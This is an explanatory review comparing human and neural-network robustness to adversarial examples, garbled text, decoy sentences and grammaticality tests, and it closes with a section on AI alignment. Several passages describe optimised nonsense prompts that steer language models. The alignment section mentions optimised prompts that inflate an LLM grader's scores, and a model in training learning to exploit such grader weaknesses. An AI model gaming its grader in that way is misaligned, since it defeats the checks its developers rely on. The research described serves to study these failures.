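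*Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could restore sentences even when the letters of every word were in random order. Its corrections removed 95% of the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to get back to the original. It also answered questions about scrambled passages almost as well as about normal ones. Most other models of the time had difficulty with such text, and a person would have to work out each word as an anagram.

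People handle some other changes better than models do. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, describe an experiment that replaced letters with digits, as in "C8t0 orang8tan" for "Cute orangutan". People decoded the sentences almost perfectly whether two or three letters had been replaced. Models did worse with three than with two, and every model gave some nonsensical answers. One turned a sentence that began "He resigned" into "Eight eighteen resigned".

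Words shown as pictures give a similar result. In *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), researchers cut eight-letter English words in half, coloured the halves differently and laid one over the other. People can still read these words, but leading models that accept images did far worse on them than on clean text, which they read almost perfectly. The task is closer to recognising a degraded photograph than to reading altered tokens. Together, these experiments don't show that either people or models are the more robust readers.

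Rewording can affect people far more than typos do. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the programme with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When it was described as leaving 400 people to die, 22% did. This 50-point difference is much larger than any loss from paraphrasing in *Brittlebench*, but Tversky and Kahneman chose the wording to produce an effect, and neither choice is wrong. Some critics also argue that the two descriptions may differ in meaning, because readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200.

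People also overlook changes that do matter. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. This resembles the excess invariance of image networks, which respond the same way even after an image's content has changed.

### Irrelevant sentences

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test. One question asked which quarterback had been 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence said that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had worn jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". It didn't answer the question, but a model that had correctly named John Elway changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

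Across sixteen models, the average score fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but this measure used the worst result from up to five altered versions of each passage, so one careless answer could lower the score. With a single altered version, people lost only 3.4 points. The models had apparently learned to look for words similar to those in the question, a shortcut that works on most passages.

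Those models are much weaker than current ones. The closest test in *Brittlebench* adds context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.6 points. But those additions weren't written to resemble an answer, so the result doesn't show how well current models ignore a decoy.

### Nonsense that works as a prompt

The text counterpart of a fooling image is a string of words that looks meaningless to people but that a model treats much like ordinary text. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for strings that make a model respond as it would to a given natural prompt. Many of the strings were unintelligible to people, yet they also worked on models they were not designed for.

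A nonsense string can even make a continuation more likely than the original text does. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) give an example where the original text is "Ruiz notes that writing also has the power" and the continuation is "to change the world". SmolLM-360M, a small language model, gave this continuation a higher probability after "Report Global feminism agenda Representatives tell Sacredixties Trying" than after the original text.

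Several words in that string relate to political change, so it isn't entirely meaningless. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites a finding that machine-made prompts that transfer best between models contain a larger share of English words. As with adversarial perturbations of images, some of the apparent nonsense may be fragments that people would also find relevant.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) searched for noisy-looking versions of ordinary texts that several models could translate back into the originals. Models trained on instructions in this form did about as well as models trained on normal instructions. This resembles the result of Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a network on photographs that looked mislabelled.

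However, these models are not making a mistake, because the search kept strings from which models could recover the meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes a similar case, a compressed style full of abbreviations and symbols that people find hard to read but models can still use to answer questions. Shorthand is just as unreadable to anyone who hasn't learned it.

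### Sentences that divide two models

Golan and colleagues used the method of controversial images, described earlier, to find pairs of sentences where two models disagreed about which sentence was more likely. One hundred native English speakers then chose the sentence they would be more likely to come across in speech or writing. With this method, the researchers didn't have to decide in advance which changes preserve meaning.

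Two of the nine models used counts of two- or three-word sequences, two were older kinds of neural network, and five were transformers, including BERT and GPT-2. All the sentences had eight words. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit comments, the models predicted people's choices about equally well. Even the two-word counts did quite well, so ordinary sentences were not enough to tell which model was most like people.

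The researchers then searched the comments for pairs of sentences that two models ranked in opposite order. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 rated the second sentence about 100 million times as probable as the first, while another transformer, ELECTRA, rated the first much more probable. All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. Vernon Roche is a video game character, so his name may have been more common in GPT-2's training text than in what those people had read or heard. Overall, the transformers GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted people's choices best on such pairs, and the two-word counts predicted them worst.

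Finally, the researchers altered natural sentences one word at a time, so that one model rated the result much less likely than the original and another rated it at least as likely. For example, they changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", and ELECTRA rated the new sentence no less likely than the original. If the second model judged sentences as people do, people should have chosen the altered sentence at least half the time. People preferred the natural sentences for all nine models tested this way.

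GPT-2 matched people best overall but fell significantly short of the noise ceiling. It belongs to the same family as the model that had scored close to 100% on brain recordings. Golan and colleagues suggest that a model can do well on natural sentences by using features that are only correlated with the ones people use, and that only unusual sentences reveal the difference. As with controversial images, the researchers were looking for failures, so the results don't show how often a model would misjudge sentences that people write.

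All nine models date from 2020 or earlier. The closest test of newer ones is *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025), in which 126 people compared 500 pairs of sentences that differed in word order. The models included Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo. GPT-2 and OLMo matched people best, and versions trained to follow instructions often matched them less well than the originals. But the researchers did not choose the pairs to make models disagree, so the test is much easier and can't show whether newer models would still prefer the altered sentences.

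### Asking about grammar or reading the probabilities

Golan and colleagues inferred the models' preferences from their probabilities. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models directly whether a sentence was grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half of which broke a rule of English, and asked about each one ten times.

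When asked whether sentences were grammatical, two versions of GPT-3 were right 59% and 56% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models answered "yes" three quarters of the time, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They also often changed their answers when asked again. Eighty people did far better on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more consistent with repetition, while the models' did not.

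Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that a model can learn grammar without learning what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the feature being tested, and checked whether the model assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. The two GPT-3 models were right nearly every time, except on nested clauses like those in the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog. On those, people were right only 47.1% of the time.

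They also gave the models the exact instructions people had received. The two GPT-3 models still performed close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people on Dentella and colleagues' own answer key. That key was open to dispute, since it marked sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical when 43% of people accepted them.

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that choosing the better of two sentences is a different task from judging one. They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found was right only 58% to 60% of the time, about the same as the models' direct answers. They also objected that Hu et al. had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as an answer of "C", for "correct".

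#### Why a cut-off fails

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that a cut-off should fail even for a model that knows grammar perfectly. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message as well as on whether it is grammatical. Suppose writers make an error in a share $\epsilon$ of sentences, and $K$ different errors are possible. For a message $m$, their theory implies that

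$$\frac{P(\text{correct sentence})}{P(\text{version with one particular error})} \approx \frac{P(m)\,(1-\epsilon)}{P(m)\,\epsilon\,(1-\epsilon)/K} = \frac{K}{\epsilon}$$

When a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence express the same message, how common the message is doesn't affect which sentence is more probable. If one sentence in 100 contains an error and there are 100 equally likely errors, the correct version is about 10,000 times as probable as any particular wrong one. But if one message is a million times as common as another, an ungrammatical sentence expressing the common message will be more probable than a grammatical one expressing the rare message. For example, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

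The researchers tested the theory on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of matched pairs. When the researchers pooled the sentences, a random grammatical one scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The gap is fairly small, and the models still got about a fifth of the matched pairs wrong, so differences in message don't explain all of their errors.

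In 2025, Leivada and colleagues tested whether ungrammatical sentences have a higher surprisal, meaning a lower probability according to the model, than other odd sentences. They gave eight models sentences about someone craving a glass of something, with endings such as "cold water", "water cold", "cold tears" and "cold laptops". The ungrammatical "water cold" should have had the highest surprisal, but in every model, impossible combinations like "cold laptops" had a higher surprisal on average. Merely strange ones like "cold tears" had about the same surprisal as the ungrammatical ones, or higher.

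High surprisal therefore doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence. This result is compatible with the theory of Hu and colleagues, since people rarely write nonsense such as "craving a glass of laptops". Both sides now agree that a sentence's probability reflects both its grammar and its meaning, but they still disagree about whether comparing matched pairs is a fair way to separate the two.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations predicted grammaticality better than the model's probabilities did. The classifier was trained on English but also worked in other languages. The activations therefore contain information about grammar that the probabilities obscure, though this doesn't show that the model uses it when asked to judge a sentence. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) found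 only a weak correlation between models' stated judgments and their probabilities for "if… then" statements.

#### Giving people the same test

In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a related claim, that people understand simple statements better than models do. People and models read statements full of names and answered questions such as whether Mary had been kissed, when the text said only that she had kissed someone else. People who could look back at the statement answered 85% of the questions correctly, and people who couldn't got 73%. GPT-5 did better than both groups. People and some of the weaker models had particular trouble with questions about kissing, hugging and greeting, which are usually mutual.

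Leivada and colleagues object that taking the text away may give models an unfair advantage, because people must then rely on memory while a model still has every word. That objection doesn't apply to GPT-5's lead over people who could look back at the text.

Rakshit and colleagues also had people rate seven difficult sentences that earlier critics had used against GPT-3. People's average ratings contradicted the critics' verdicts on six of them. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 when the question was neutral, and at 0.89 when the model was told to answer as a linguist who studies everyday usage. When told to answer as a linguist who studies formal rules, it agreed with the critics on five of the seven. Seven sentences are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the instructions evidently affect which idea of grammar a model applies.

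Later models also gave steadier answers. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) found that ChatGPT-4 changed its answers less often than ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. But models are still inconsistent on difficult questions. *M-GATE* (2026) tested newer models in many languages on grammar questions chosen to be hard, and most scored close to chance. A model's accuracy typically differed by 22 percentage points between the best and worst of three runs in the same language, about twice what the small number of questions would explain.

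Part of this instability comes from the randomness with which a chatbot normally picks its words. Developers can turn this randomness down almost to zero, so that the chatbot nearly always gives the same answer to the same question. People, by contrast, may change an answer because they are tired, have learned something from earlier questions, or take a repeated question as a hint that they were wrong.

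## What the brittleness does and does not show

People often conclude from adversarial examples that neural networks don't see as people do. Written out, the argument is:

1. A tiny change to an image switches the network's answer.
2. The same change leaves people's answers alone.
3. Two systems that used the same features in the same way would respond alike.
4. Therefore networks and people don't use the same features in the same way.

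The fourth statement follows from the first three. Nobody disputes the first for ordinary networks, and it holds for many photographs even with robust networks. The second needs qualifying, and the third is false as stated.

### Do people's answers stay the same?

People still call the altered vase a vase, but the forced-choice experiments showed that such static biases them slightly. The safer claim is therefore that the same change affects people far less than it affects networks. This supports only the weaker conclusion that networks give some faint evidence much more weight than people do.

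A more common objection is that nobody has attacked a person's vision with the access an attacker has to a network. Wichmann and Geirhos therefore treat the claim that people have no adversarial examples as a conjecture. The objection is strong against the claim that human vision is robust, but it is weaker here. Suppose engineers made a perfect digital copy of one woman's visual system and attacked it by following its gradient. They might well find a tiny change to a picture that turned the copy's answer from "dog" to "bird". The woman would also answer "bird" if she saw the changed picture, so the copy would have adversarial examples and still see exactly as she does.

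A network's adversarial examples mostly don't fool people, which is evidence that the network differs from them. That would remain true even if someone found other pictures that did fool people. Having adversarial examples is not in itself evidence of a difference.

Perturbations that fool one network often fail to fool another. Most of those that Szegedy and colleagues made against one digit classifier didn't fool a second, so by this argument those two networks don't use the same features in the same way either. The conclusion, read strictly, is true of almost any two systems, so it is only interesting if networks differ from people more than they differ from one another.

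Comparisons like this also tend to favor people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human competence. An attacked network is tested on the worst picture that thousands of search steps could find, while the person is usually an attentive adult looking at a picture designed to fool the network.

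### The same knowledge behind different answers

The premise that similar systems would respond alike fails in a simple thought experiment. Take a network and make an exact copy. In front of both, put a filter that shrinks the picture, but let the original's filter keep one pixel from each 2 × 2 block while the copy's filter takes the block's average. Now add a checkerboard to a photograph, raising and lowering alternate pixels by 4 steps out of 255. The change in each average is

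$$\frac{4 - 4 + 4 - 4}{4} = 0$$

so the copy receives exactly the numbers it would have received without the checkerboard. The original receives a change of 4 steps in every pixel, and by choosing which blocks get the pattern one way up and which the other, an attacker could switch its answer. Yet from the filter onwards the two networks have the same features, the same weights and the same way of deciding.

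Two people can differ in the same way. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, but some have four, as many birds do. A patch of plumage that looks vivid to one birdwatcher may look plain to another who knows just as much about birds.

The linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers comparing people with machines have neglected this distinction, although psychologists who study infants and animals rely on it. For example, babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, so they expect things to fall. They drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

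A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than a failure to speak would have been.

Firestone describes several constraints that can make people and networks answer differently even if they share the underlying knowledge:

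- **The eye and the screen.** Some perturbations are too small to change what an ordinary display shows, so they never reach the viewer.
- **The allowed answers.** A classifier has to choose from its list, while a person can describe a picture in any words. Even two people looking at Michelangelo's *David* might answer "man" and "marble" without seeing it differently.
- **The task.** People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy collapses. Networks shown the same patches got worse gradually, which suggested a basic difference. But researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing networks instead, the networks' accuracy collapsed abruptly too.

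The premise should therefore say that two systems that used the same features in the same way would respond alike if they also received the same input, had the same answers to choose from and were doing the same task.

#### Can these constraints explain adversarial examples?

The eye's filtering of images explains some of the difference between people and networks, but an attacker who knows about a filter can design a perturbation that still works after filtering. Elsayed and colleagues did this in 2018 with a simulation of the eye, and the perturbations fooled other networks far more often than people. People could easily see the perturbations, so poor eyesight can't explain the gap.

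Firestone uses the same experiment as the main example of how a human limitation can make a machine's mistakes more human-like. That reading looks weaker now, because Veerabadran and colleagues later found no reliable benefit from imitating the eye. The effect on people may have come from attacking many networks at once.

The list of allowed answers can't explain the vase either, because "vase" was on the network's list and the network had just given that answer. The list matters more for fooling images, but it doesn't fully explain those either. Dujmović and colleagues gave people four labels to choose from and showed them one of two sets of fooling images for the same ten categories, such as "penguin". People agreed with the network well above the chance level of 25% on one set and significantly below it on the other. The researchers had picked the sets as the best and worst cases, so a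 gap was expected. But if the network's "penguin" category were close to the human one, even the worst images it confidently labelled "penguin" shouldn't have led people away from that answer.

Firestone's own example of a difference that survives fair testing is judging whether two things are the same, which doesn't involve perturbations. In 2018, Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all did about as well as guessing. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. The shapes were plain and there were only two answers, so neither eyesight nor the choice of labels can explain the difference. Firestone adds that Funke and colleagues found an inefficient, brute-force solution for networks. The 2018 result is therefore good evidence about how those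 networks learned, but much weaker evidence about what no network can learn.

### Four conclusions of increasing strength

People draw at least four different conclusions from adversarial examples, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| Networks and people have different decision rules, so they don't answer alike on every image | Yes, and a single image is enough |
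| They rely on different features | Not from the attack alone, though other experiments partly support it |
| They are different kinds of system | No |
| Networks don't understand what they classify | No |

The second conclusion fails to follow because two systems can use identical features and weight them differently. Suppose that a visible shape $s$ and a faint texture $t$ are each 1 in a photograph of a vase and −1 in a photograph of a cat, and that both systems answer "vase" if their score is positive:

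$$\text{person} = 10s + 0.5t, \qquad \text{network} = s + 2t$$

The person and the network agree on every ordinary photograph. If an attacker reverses only the texture in a picture of a vase, the person's score drops from 10.5 to 9.5, and the person still answers "vase". The network's score drops from 3 to −1, so it now answers "cat".

People and networks probably differ both in which features they use and in how much weight they give them. People respond a little to some perturbations, which suggests that they share some features with networks but weight them very differently. But the perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and many late-layer metamers look like static, so ordinary networks seem to have some features that people don't use at all.

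The brittleness depends too much on training to show that networks and brains are different kinds of system. Gaziv and colleagues changed only the training of one network design and got perturbations that strongly affected people. Networks also do not form a group that excludes people. In the 2026 test of robust networks, they agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people. Networks and brains may still be different kinds of system for other reasons, such as how they learn.

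Being fooled once does not show a lack of understanding. If it did, nobody would understand anything. People who miss the error in the question about Moses and the ark still know that the ark was Noah's. Brittleness does count against an image classifier if understanding "dog" includes recognising dogs reliably however the picture is altered, but few people could meet that standard for everything they understand.

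### The wider case against networks as models of vision

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument for a deep difference, which draws on more than adversarial examples. They contend that networks "account for almost no results from psychological research". They object that most comparisons only measure how well a network predicts people's answers or brain activity over a mixed set of pictures. A network could predict these well by using features that merely accompany the ones people use, so they want experiments that change one property of the picture at a time.

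The paper lists adversarial examples first among the differences between networks and people, but its evidence for them is fooling images, which are the weaker kind. It rejects the suggestion that these images are a network's equivalent of visual illusions, because human illusions are nothing like them and people don't need special training to resist fooling images.

Other items on the list tell us more about how networks see:

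- People recognise a silhouette of a camel by its overall outline. Networks coped better when researchers rearranged the camel's parts than when they roughened its edges, while people showed the opposite pattern.
- People who have learned a shape made of several lines rarely confuse it with a version in which a line has moved from above its neighbour to below it. Networks often did, even after training on such relations.
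- A square drawn around two short lines makes it harder for people to see whether the lines are aligned, but adding more squares makes it easier again, apparently because the squares form a group of their own. Standard networks don't show this.
- Networks can memorise random labels for about a million pictures of static, which no person could do.

Training data might explain such differences, as it explains much of the texture bias. Bowers and colleagues respond with an experiment in which a network first learned to rely on shape. The researchers then kept 49 of its 50 layers unchanged while teaching it new objects that it could identify by shape or by another cue, such as the colour of one segment. The network relied on the other cue, while people relied on shape. This shows that a preference for shape learned in one task doesn't automatically carry over to the next, though it doesn't rule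 out that some kind of training could produce a lasting one.

#### The replies

In one of the replies published with the article, Wichmann, Geirhos and Simon Kornblith agree that networks' vulnerability to attack is a real difference, but object that any such list describes only the networks of its time. Networks used to cope badly with distorted images and rely on texture, and some no longer do. They add that for many of the listed effects, no other model that works from actual images succeeds either. In their own review, Wichmann and Geirhos call networks "promising" but "not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects.

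Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, see the opposite trend, with networks' strategies becoming less human-like as the networks get larger and more accurate. The two views can be reconciled, since a network can become more accurate on distorted images while the parts of the picture it relies on become less like the ones people use. Linsley and Serre still think better training could fix the problem.

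In their commentary, Christopher Summerfield and Jessica Thompson attribute the failures to the task networks are trained on. They compare networks to patients with damage towards the back of the brain, who can't put an object's parts together or keep track of several objects in space. Those abilities depend on a second visual pathway, the dorsal stream, which represents where things are and guides action. A network trained only to name single objects in photographs doesn't need to develop anything similar. If they are right, the failures show what the network's training left out.

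In another reply, Galit Yovel and Naphtali Abudarham dispute that networks explain so little. They point out that turning a face upside down hurts people's recognition far more than turning other objects does, and that some networks show the same effect while earlier hand-built models don't. Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam agree more with Bowers. In their brain-imaging comparisons, networks matched the lower visual areas well for pictures of real objects but didn't match the higher areas.

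#### What would count as a good test

*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a January 2026 post on the philosophy-of-science blog Error Statistics, addresses the dispute using the general rule that data support a claim only if the method could have revealed that the claim was false. By this standard, predicting human responses better than rival models is poor evidence that a network uses human-like features, because a network with quite different features might also have outperformed them.

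The rule also applies to the opposite claim. When a perturbation fools a network but not a person, this is weak evidence that the two use different features, because it could easily have happened if they used the same features with different weights. The forced-choice experiments were a better test. If people were completely insensitive to the perturbations, their choices would have stayed at 50%, but they moved away from it.

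### Real patterns, noise or artefacts

Whether a network's fragile features count as mistakes depends on what they are. Ilyas and colleagues argued that they are real patterns in photographs, and their critics suspected noise. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner (2020) proposes a third possibility, that they are artefacts, which are systematic patterns an instrument produces through its interaction with the world, such as lens flare in a photograph. An artefact misleads anyone who doesn't know where it came from, but it can also carry information. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn itself hasn't changed, and someone who understands this Doppler effect can use it to measure the train's speed.

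Buckner's most exact example comes from mathematics. A signal that jumps between −1 and 1 can be approximated by adding up smooth waves:

$$f_n(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

Near each jump, the approximation overshoots, reaching about 1.18 instead of 1. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but exaggerates the signal's height. In a heartbeat recording, it could help a doctor time the beats but cause serious errors in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

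If fragile features are real patterns, a network that uses them is detecting something most people miss, as a birdwatcher with an extra colour receptor might. Buckner speculates that this may be why networks do so well at problems such as predicting how proteins fold, where the useful patterns may be too complex for people to grasp. If the features are artefacts, we can learn from them about the network's processing, and engineers may be able to remove them. Researchers removed faint checkerboards from the pictures made by image generators after tracing them to a particular operation in the network.

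The experiment with mislabelled photographs makes pure noise unlikely as a general explanation, since a network trained on the perturbations could recognise ordinary pictures. It distinguishes real patterns from artefacts less clearly. Eric Wallace objected that the perturbations might simply have transferred what the first network had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that the perturbations could have transferred only fragile features, so those features must still be useful.

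Buckner suggests checking whether a pattern turns up in many networks of different designs, because an artefact of one design should not turn up in the others. But in the 2025 experiments on superposition, separately trained networks had the same overlaps between features when the data determined how the features were arranged. Those overlaps are artefacts in Buckner's sense, so finding a pattern in many networks doesn't prove that it exists in the world.

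Buckner's proposal also complicates the argument about people. "Different features" could mean that networks pick up real evidence people can't, which would be a difference in sensitivity, or that they distort evidence people use correctly, which would be a defect. An attack that switches the network's answer looks the same in both cases.

### Ordinary accuracy and chosen inputs

High accuracy on a test set does not show that a network will withstand attack, and this holds whether or not the disputed premises are true. Test accuracy is an average over pictures that nobody chose to cause errors, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that do. A fault that affects one input in a billion hardly changes the average and may never trouble an ordinary user, but someone who finds that input can submit it every day. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell to zero under attack is the extreme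 case.

Such attacks also work with physical objects. Buckner describes stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned glasses that made face-recognition software identify a woman as one of her male colleagues 88% of the time. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including some used in healthcare and law enforcement, to resist attempts by outsiders to change the systems' behavior by exploiting weaknesses.

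Someone sorting holiday pictures can rely on a network that labels 95% of ordinary photographs correctly, but that figure does not apply when somebody with a reason to cause errors controls the input. How much the vulnerability matters therefore depends on who can supply the pictures and what they would gain. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a row of false fronts, and the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* calls their apparent success a façade. Both descriptions overstate the case, because the networks do classify ordinary photographs accurately.

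### A warm-up for AI alignment?

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for AI alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. In both cases, people want a system to behave well on a vast number of possible inputs but can check only a tiny share of them. After more than a decade of work, even the most robust networks still assign confident labels to images that mean nothing to people. Salvatore and colleagues warn that good behaviour over all possible images and texts may be even harder to achieve.

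The comparison has some force. Recognising a cat is about the easiest test of whether a network agrees with people, since nearly everyone gives the same answer and can check it at a glance. If engineers can't make a network reliable at this, they have little reason to assume that a model's concept of "harmless" or "honest" will hold up under a determined search for exceptions. Salvatore and colleagues also cite an attack on language models used as graders, in which the models gave better grades in response to an optimised prompt. Developers sometimes use one model's grades to train another, so the model being trained could learn to exploit such a weakness without any human attacker.

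But an adversarial example exposes a failure to recognise something, which is different from having the wrong values. A driver who misreads a road sign may have excellent values, and a con artist can understand exactly what other people want and not care. A system with flawless perception could still pursue the wrong goals, so robust classification can't be enough for alignment. It may not be strictly necessary either, if people can limit what a system is able to do and catch its mistakes in time.

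The methods don't carry over easily either. Adversarial training works because researchers can say in advance which changes shouldn't matter, namely any change smaller than ε. Nobody has a similar threshold for values, because changing one word of a request can turn a harmless favour into a crime, while a long rewrite may leave it morally unchanged. People also disagree about many cases, so there is often no agreed label to train towards. A large part of the work of alignment is deciding which differences matter, which is already settled when the task is to recognise a cat.

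The geometry is weak evidence that alignment will be harder, because the dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues measured for images have no obvious counterpart for honesty or harm. The more modest version of their claim is easier to defend. A system that behaves well on every case its developers thought to try may still behave badly on a case that a person or a training process has searched for.
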